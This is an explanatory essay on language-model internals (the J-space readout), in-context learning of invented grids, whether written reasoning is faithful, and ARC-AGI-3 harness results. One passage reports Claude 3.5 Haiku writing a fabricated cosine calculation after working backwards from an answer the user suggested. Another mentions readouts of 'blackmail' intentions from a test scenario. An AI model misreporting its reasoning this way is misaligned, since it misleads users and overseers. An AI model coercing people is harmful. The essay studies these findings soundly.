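Much of what a language model does apparently doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and, in the J-space, replaced each passage's language with another. When they changed "Spanish" to "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. "Spanish" was in the readout in all these tasks, but the model depended on it only to name the language or answer questions that required knowing which language it was.

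Line wrapping is an even clearer case. A model continuing a text with fixed-width lines must keep some count of characters to know where to break each line. While Sonnet 4.5 wrapped lines, no numbers appeared in the readout, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. The model could therefore bring the count into the J-space when it had to report it or use it in a new way.

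These swaps each targeted one concept. To find out what the J-space does in general, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, since removing those would have stopped it from giving its answer. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions in ordinary text changed much less. In a wider set of 14 tasks, some scores barely changed, while others fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

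| Little or no loss | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning, but the table suggests another explanation. Every task on the left lets the model choose from a few options or find the answer in the text, while those on the right require it to produce new words. Removing J-lens vectors may make it harder for the model to produce words it would have used a little later, even though the researchers spared the most likely next tokens.

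This can't be the whole explanation, because the model still wrote fluent text. It also did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, even though writing out the reasoning meant generating far more words. That result fits the researchers' account that text can hold the intermediate results the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

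They admit that they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. If "automatic" only means that the model can do a task without the J-space, the division describes the results but doesn't explain them. A further experiment helps by keeping the concept the same and changing what the model has to do with it. The model read sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. When that concept was removed from the early J-space layers, the model could still name it. But when told to name a different country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often as it did with the concept intact. It apparently needed the early J-space representation to avoid giving the obvious answer.

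### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and share selected information through a small common store. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, compare that store with the J-space in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

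Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space does what their theory requires of a workspace, because many later computations can use its contents. They are less sure about its capacity, because twenty-five active vectors seem like a lot compared with the three or four items that human working memory can hold, though several vectors might represent one idea.

Further tests supported that suspicion. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them, including words the model had not yet read, appeared in the J-space after the model had read the first few. The J-space therefore represented the category rather than storing the list. A new category replaced the old one within a few words.

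Tasks also competed for space. When the model had to copy a sentence while silently solving an arithmetic problem, the answer appeared near the top of the readout in 95 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 72 per cent when it also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruits.

Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as it does in the brain's workspace according to their theory. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by ending sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it settled close to one country or the other.

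The biggest difference is that the brain's workspace can keep information active through loops, whereas a forward pass runs once through a fixed number of layers. In the arithmetic example, the first intermediate result reached the top of the readout only at layer 71, which left few layers for further steps. To reason for longer, the model has to write text and read it back in later passes.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested another test, based on learning to connect two events separated by a delay. In the language-model version, the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed looking in the J-space for confidence and error detection, and Gurnee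 and colleagues report tentative signs of self-monitoring there.

### A list of concepts or a model of the problem?

A readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the lens's main limitations. In the cup game, a readout of "coin", "button", "A" and "C" would look the same whether the coin was under A and the button under C or the other way round. A model of the game has to distinguish these two states.

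The arithmetic swaps show that the forward pass contains more than an unordered list. Replacing 42 with 63 moved the answer towards 70, while replacing 21 with 63 moved it towards 133, so the number's effect depended on its place in the calculation. The most likely reason is depth, since a number that appears earlier still has to go through the multiplication. But giving each number a place in a sequence of steps is different from recording how several objects are related.

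Those relations may be stored in a form the lens can't detect. Feng and Steinhardt found that language models link a person to a country with matching labels that have no obvious names in ordinary language. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens. For "photosynthesis" it shows a fragment, "phot", and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readouts. In the collected commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research suggest that a model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. They accept that the J-space shows a privileged set of representations, but doubt that the evidence yet establishes a single workspace.

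Gurnee and colleagues also tried a more expressive tool, the oracle lens, which trains a second model to describe activations in short phrases. At one point in a test about blackmail, the ordinary lens showed only "black", while the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". These phrases give much more detail about who might do what to whom. But a language model wrote them, so some of the grammar may have come from that model rather than the activations. On average, the phrases accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in a rescaled version of the activations.

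The swap experiments can't settle this question because they changed a concept at every token position. In a better test, researchers would give the model a text in which Alice lives in France and Bob lives in China, change only Alice's country in the J-space, and then ask about both people. If the answers about her country's capital, currency and language all changed and the answers about Bob didn't, the J-space would represent at least two facts separately. That result still wouldn't show that the model could update those facts correctly if Alice moved.

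The J-space is probably too small to store a whole situation at one position. One or two unrelated ideas per layer would not be enough for the seven boxes in Tang and colleagues' experiment. But attention can fetch other details from earlier in the text, which fits their finding that models gather the relevant statements only when they reach the question. The J-space would then hold the few results needed for the current step, while the rest of the situation stayed spread across the text and its activations.

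## How can a model with fixed weights take in a problem it has never met?

People often ask language models about things that did not exist when training ended, such as a new company's rules or a game someone has just made up. Because the weights normally stay fixed during use, the model can hold new information only in its activations or in the text. Some researchers argue that holding information this way isn't enough for real learning.

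### The argument from fixed weights

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, has made the argument in two interviews. In the first, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that events don't surprise language models in any meaningful sense, and that a model makes no adjustment when a user's reply differs from what it predicted. In the second, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he ridiculed the idea of getting PhD-level expertise from "something that doesn't learn at all anymore".

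François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test how well systems adapt to new tasks, makes a similar case in the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a static database that retrieves patterns close to those in its training data and is "inherently poor at adaptation".

The argument has three premises:

- The weights do not change while people use the model.
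- Without a change in the weights, a model can only retrieve what training stored.
- The world is far too big for any training set to cover, so new problems will keep coming.

If all three are true, the model will fail on problems that differ enough from its training data. The first is true of ordinary use. The third, which Sutton and Javed call the "big world hypothesis", is plausible. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Nobody could write good training data for it without first working out how it should fly.

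The dispute is therefore about the second premise. Patel objected that a model solving a maths problem often writes that its approach is wrong and tries another. Sutton replied that a model predicts what it should say next, not how the world will respond. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed accepted that extra context changes a model's state and that the model uses the new state in its next prediction, but he doesn't count this as learning.

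If learning means changing the weights, Javed is right by definition. Whether a model can take in a new problem is a separate question, and we can answer it by testing whether the model's changed state can hold a structure that wasn't in the training data and whether the model can use that structure.

### An invented map in the activations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave language models a structure of this kind. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid. They then generated a list of words by moving at random between neighbours on the grid, and showed Llama-3.1-8B only that list. Sixteen words can fill the grid in about 2.6 trillion ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same layout, so the model had almost certainly never seen this one.

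The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages in the two dimensions in which they varied most. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) ‖*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*)‖²

Here *h*(*i*) is the average activation for word *i*, and *A*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly, so Park and colleagues inferred that the model first learns the layout and then uses it.

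The model still represented the words' usual meanings alongside the new layout. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two strongest dimensions still showed the days in their usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) gives a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head to predict that whatever followed a word earlier will follow it again. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" reappears. Previous-token heads record which word came before each position, and induction heads use that record to find what followed the current word last time. Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so this rule always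 gives a valid answer without a map.

Arditi switched off different heads in the same model and measured the total probability it gave to valid next words. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
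| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Turning off the top 32 induction heads cut the score by more than half, but the plot still looked like the grid. So an intact map was not enough for good predictions.

The map may be a by-product of the copying. Previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always its neighbour on the grid. Arditi took 16 random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and found that a plot of the results showed the grid. But mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears only much later in the model's input, since the mixing begins with the first few words.

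Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation, because the model improved more slowly than it would if it could repeat a link after the link had appeared once or twice. But this rules out only perfect copying, since a real induction circuit may need a link to appear more often.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model uses copying and a real map at the same time. They mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring of the same 16 words, and found both layouts in the activations, in separate sets of dimensions. They also computed the average difference between activations in grid and ring contexts. Adding this difference to the activations in a ring context moved the model's predictions 45 per cent of the way towards those it made in a grid context, while adding random directions had almost no effect.

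Their other evidence is weaker. They copied late activations from a grid context into a ring context, and the model then favoured grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring walk. But those words had been adjacent in the grid walk, so the copied activations may already have contained an induction circuit's prediction from that context. Their normalised energy for the ring should fall as a map forms, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew. The model probably predicts the next word mostly by copying, so a test of the map needs questions that copying can't answer.

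### From the map to an answer

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) devised such questions in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, but first they made a small change to the original task. In one condition, the walk was the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the model's answer. Open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families reliably gave a valid next word in the first condition but struggled in the second, although their activations represented the layout at least as well as in the first.

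Arditi's explanation fits this result. An induction circuit looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. When formatting tokens follow the walk, the current token is not a word on the grid, so the circuit has nothing useful to look up.

In the main test, the models read the walk and then pairs of words that were two squares apart in the same direction, and had to complete a new pair. Words two squares apart never follow each other directly in a walk, so the models couldn't answer by simple copying. On the 4×4 grid, they got about 40 per cent right.

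Even that figure probably overstates how much they used the map. A 4×4 grid has only eight such pairs, and the prompt showed six of them. Those six pairs and the word in the question account for 13 of the 16 words, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

Failure to understand the rule doesn't fully explain the models' errors, because some models got more than 75 per cent right when Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt. Longer walks didn't help. The researchers also found that the words' activations reflected the layout less clearly in the example pairs than in the walk, so the map was weaker where the model needed it to work out the rule.

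Matsutani and colleagues found that worked examples partly fix this problem in their fruit-grid version of the same test. Each example had its own walk, pairs and answer. With 32 examples, the words in the final question's pairs reflected the layout better, and the model's attention shifted from the pairs towards the walk.

Elimination also explains much of the improvement. Shuffling the final walk destroyed the information about the layout, yet the small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. Three newer closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, did clearly worse after the shuffle, so they had been using the layout. With 32 examples and no written reasoning, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80 per cent right, far above the one third that perfect elimination would give.

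Every example used a different arrangement, so the model couldn't copy the answer from the examples and could only learn from them how to get an answer from a walk. Even examples from graphs of other shapes helped. A strong model can therefore learn from context alone both a new layout and a way to use it.

Together, these experiments contradict the claim that a model with fixed weights can only retrieve what training stored. Training supplies the general ability to build and read such maps, but it can't supply this particular one. The experiments also show that a model may represent a new structure but not use it until something in the context prompts it to, a weakness that the argument from fixed weights doesn't account for.

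### What writing adds to a forward pass

Some new problems need more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows. In a network with 80 layers, a calculation can go through at most 80 layers before the model produces a token. A longer prompt adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

Networks can get round this limit when the steps combine, as they do in a long series of swaps. But not every task allows this. Take the rule "if the number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one", and apply it ten times to 7:

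7 → 22 → 11 → 34 → 17 → 52 → 26 → 13 → 40 → 20 → 10

The next operation depends on the current number, so there is no obvious way to combine the steps in advance. A model that writes down each number has to compute only one step at a time. Each written token starts another pass through all the layers, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text.

Writing can also make it easier to keep track of a changing situation. The models tested on StateBench could find a variable's latest stated value but couldn't work out its current value from a long series of changes. If a model writes the new value after each change, it only has to find the latest value and apply the next change. It can't delete a mistake, but it can write a correction and use that instead.

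Chollet changed his view once models began to reason in this way. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first version of his ARC puzzles, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4o. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that was "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison 2024). o3 had been trained on ARC's public training puzzles, so the format was familiar, but the test puzzles were new. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he now includes chains of thought among the methods that let a model modify its own state to handle an unfamiliar task. He still thinks that scaling up training alone doesn't produce flexible intelligence.

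Lepori and colleagues also gave their test to four closed reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Each model received a walk of 1,500 words when the words were arranged in a grid, or 1,500 pairs of neighbouring words when they were arranged in a line. Some did much better than the open models on lines, but all did very badly on grids.

The two Gemini models could apply the rule almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they must have had trouble working out the layout or using it. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. The grader accepted these descriptions even if the models put words in the wrong places. Telling the models the grid size improved their results, but they still made errors.

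A patient person could solve the task on paper. A 4×4 grid has 24 pairs of neighbours, and a walk of 1,500 steps will almost certainly include them all. The four words with only two neighbours go in the corners, and the other words can be placed from there. The 2025 models could write enough text to do this, but they didn't reliably find or carry out such a method. The newer models in Matsutani and colleagues' study did well without written reasoning, but they had worked examples, so we can't tell from the two results how newer models would do with written reasoning and no examples.

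### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

If a model writes out a map and then answers correctly, it may have used the map, or it may have found the answer another way and written a plausible map. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. The most direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes to match. In the number sequence above, changing 17 to 19 should make the next number 58 instead of 52.

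In a cruder test, Lepori and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning. It often did worse, both on the grid and line questions and at predicting the next word, so the reasoning text, or the extra computation that came with writing it, had been useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave mixed results, and in many cases it did much better with no written reasoning.

Removing Flash's written reasoning improved its score, which is still evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. The reasoning seems to have led the model away from a better answer. Lepori and colleagues tentatively suggest that without the written reasoning, Flash had to rely on the map in its activations, which was sometimes more accurate than the one it wrote down.

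The J-space experiments provide further evidence for this. After Gurnee and colleagues removed much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space, writing out the steps helped the model with school mathematics.

In other cases, the model derives its written steps from the answer. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, and suggested a final answer in the user's message. The model wrote a value for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but tracing its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a value that fitted.

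These results are compatible. In the mathematics problems, the model needed intermediate results, and the text was the best remaining place to get them. In the cosine problem, the model couldn't do the calculation but already had an answer to aim for. We should therefore expect written reasoning to be most faithful when a problem needs many steps and the prompt doesn't suggest an answer. Even then, the text may leave out something that influenced the model, so a correct written map is good evidence of how the model solved a problem, but not proof.

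### What is lost when the context ends

The argument from fixed weights is stronger about what happens afterwards. A model that has worked out a new grid from a walk through it stores nothing about the grid in its weights, so it has to read the walk again in a new conversation.

Software around the model can save some of what the model worked out. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reply published on LessWrong, argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. For example, the system could save a note of each word's coordinates and add it to the next prompt. Lepori and colleagues' results suggest that such a note might be more useful than the original walk, because models did much better when the coordinates were in the prompt.

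But some skills are hard to put in a note. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and need two or three years to learn to walk again by watching their feet. Someone else could not learn to walk that way just by reading a description. The invented grids are tiny and easy to describe, so they can't show whether context could replace this kind of long practice.

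Engineers can also let the weights change. Javed mentions the code editor Cursor, which updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data collected from many users. MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* (2025) describes test-time training, which temporarily updates part of a model while it is in use and can improve results on unfamiliar problems as much as sixfold. Fixed weights are therefore a design choice, though a model doesn't keep what it learns from a temporary update either.

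The main obstacle to permanent updates is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example damages what the network has already learned. Large batches of data from many users reduce the damage, but a model that learns from one person has only a single stream of examples. Sutton thinks the problem can be solved by giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and by regularly adding new units with random weights, so that the network can keep learning. Javed says these methods would require training a new model from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn while it learns everything else.

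## How far does a missing world model explain failures on novel problems?

A language model may fail on an unfamiliar problem because it has no usable model of the problem, but also because it lost track of what it had worked out, mistook the problem for a familiar one, or never tried the actions that would have revealed the rules. Older experiments could rarely separate these explanations. A set of games released in March 2026 comes closer to doing so, because researchers have run the same language models on them with better and worse memory.

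### Altered problems and long puzzles

In 2024 researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turned 100 school maths problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and adding an irrelevant detail cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

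A model that represented the pile of kiwis would have no reason to remove any. But a model that had learned from exam questions that every number matters could make the same error. These results are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added discs, even when the prompt included the algorithm.

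Alex Lawsen replied that many of these failures came from the test itself. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, but the scoring still counted them as failures. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could solve the fifteen-disc puzzle. That is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because many such programs are already on the web.

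Neither objection explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce roughly 100 correct Hanoi moves but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The Apple team suggested that the web contains few worked examples of that puzzle. If so, familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the number of steps.

### Two generations of grid puzzles

Chollet designed his first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, so that nobody could prepare for them. Each puzzle has a different rule for transforming coloured grids, which the solver must work out from a few before-and-after pairs and apply to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a solver needs only the basic ideas about objects, shapes and numbers that children usually have by the age of four.

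The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles with a brute-force search through hand-written operations. OpenAI's o3 did far better in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in March 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent on limited hardware. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, compared 82 approaches and interpreted the drop between the two sets as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. The gap almost closed within the year, and ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first set and 95.8 per cent on the second.

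It is unclear how much of this progress comes from adapting to new puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, suspects that models have practised on similar puzzles. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) cites a piece of Gemini 3's reasoning as evidence. The model received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, but it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is how ARC puzzles assign colours to numbers. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train a model on the successful reasoning. The test puzzles would then no longer be very new to the model.

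### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of practice less useful. It has 135 games, of which 25 are public, and the private games use mostly different mechanics. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. No text explains the controls or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and avoid conventions such as green for "go". The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

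Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The statement that humans can solve every game therefore doesn't mean that most people can solve any given game.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is roughly the median for the people who finished the level. Reasoning between actions costs nothing. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. In practice, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline. An AI can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

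Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. An AI that finished only the first level of every such game, using four times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.4 per cent. The best models scored about the same at launch in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40 per cent.

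### What went wrong in May

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examined 160 replays. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent. The team wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then use it to paint a copy of a target pattern. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed that another key poured the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

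Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation or as Flood-It, a game about filling areas with colour. It treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout.

In the third kind of failure, a model finished a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough for this to work. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus now assumed that it should click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

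In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, Opus identified the reflection by its fourth move. GPT-5.5 also described the reflection but kept going back to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any.

ARC Prize attributed the most common failure to a false world model. But at least four explanations could account for failures like these, and they predict different things:

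- No world model: the model can't turn separate observations into a rule for the whole game, so a better memory should help little.
- Lost memory: the model works out a rule but loses it before it can use it, so preserving its reasoning should raise the score without any change to the weights.
- Misleading analogies: the model takes its theory from a familiar game, so it should do worst when a new game only looks familiar.
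- Weak exploration: the model never tries the actions that would reveal the rule, so it should lack observations rather than conclusions.

Weak exploration doesn't explain the failure on cd82, since Opus had seen both effects within six moves. It may have played a part in ar25, where Opus discovered only at step 227 that it could move the line of reflection. A 2025 contest on a preview of ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much exploration helps. The winner, a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58 per cent. No large language model came close to that score when ARC-AGI-3 launched, although the contest used different games.

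GPT-5.5's guesses about Breakout and Flood-It are good evidence of misleading analogies. However, they come from a special run in which ARC Prize prompted the model to describe how it interpreted each game, which may have encouraged it to compare them with games it knew. It is also impossible to determine from the replays whether a model failed to form a rule or formed one and then lost it.

### The same model with a better memory

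OpenAI tested the memory explanation in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness, the software that controlled what the model saw and remembered between moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them.

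The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold no more than about 42 frames. If the same limit applied to Opus 4.7 in May, the harness would have dropped the start of ka59 soon after the model reached the second level.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarised old context instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

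Both runs used the same weights, so the low score did not show that the model was unable to learn these games. Lost memory explains a large part of its failure. But OpenAI changed the two settings together and gave no score for either alone, so we can't tell whether the model was mainly losing reasoning in which it had already worked out the rules, or losing the record of past events it needed to work them out.

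Memory doesn't explain all of the failures, because 38.3 per cent is still a low score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games.

Chollet accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but not to general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize has good reason to make this distinction, since a custom harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. In ARC Prize's tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

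Another harness, Schema, comes closer to testing the world-model explanation. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used it to make models build an explicit world model of each game. The model decides which parts of the picture are objects, writes the rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games.

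| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained and old context summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last score is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. They may also have tuned the harness to the public games. Schema also improves memory and planning, so we can't credit the whole gain to the explicit rules. Still, a model that can write a working program for an unfamiliar game can build a world model of it. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol either didn't build world models or couldn't keep them. Similarly, the models that learned invented grids often needed worked examples before they used the layout they had represented.

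### Better models or more practice?

Scores also rose with the official harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, almost four times the previous record. The model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning.

But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, found a much smaller improvement over the previous version, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

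A model can't learn a game's rules by exploring before its first move, so Opus 5 must have inferred them from what it knew about similar games. GPT-5.5 also relied on analogy when it mistook ls20 for Breakout. A correct analogy saves a great deal of exploration, so good results on conventional games are weak evidence of how a model handles new ones. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall.

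### GPT-6 Astra and its notes

In September, ARC Prize used two harnesses to test GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, the set it uses to test commercial models. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and summarises long conversations. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

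| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best scores with each harness, and they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 percentage points.

The bottom row may help to separate the two kinds of memory. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, and the jump from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent must have come from a better record of the game. But ARC Prize can't inspect the state that OpenAI's software preserves, so it can't check this or tell whether that state contains a model of the game's rules or just a history of what worked.

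*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit. Similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3 per cent, even on the easier public games. The adapter let Astra use an ability that the earlier model apparently had to a much smaller degree.

Astra's readable notes are the best evidence that it built explicit world models. In the game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Astra recorded the current lengths, the position of each control on the screen and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, its notes gave the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

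These notes have separate variables that Astra could update one at a time and use in its plans. That comes close to an explicit world model, although it is in text rather than in the activations. The case would be stronger if researchers changed one length in the notes and Astra's next moves changed to match.

Astra also explored efficiently. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. These counts include the actions it took to learn the rules, so it can't have succeeded by blind trial and error. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. For the best models, at least, weak exploration no longer explains failure well in games like these.

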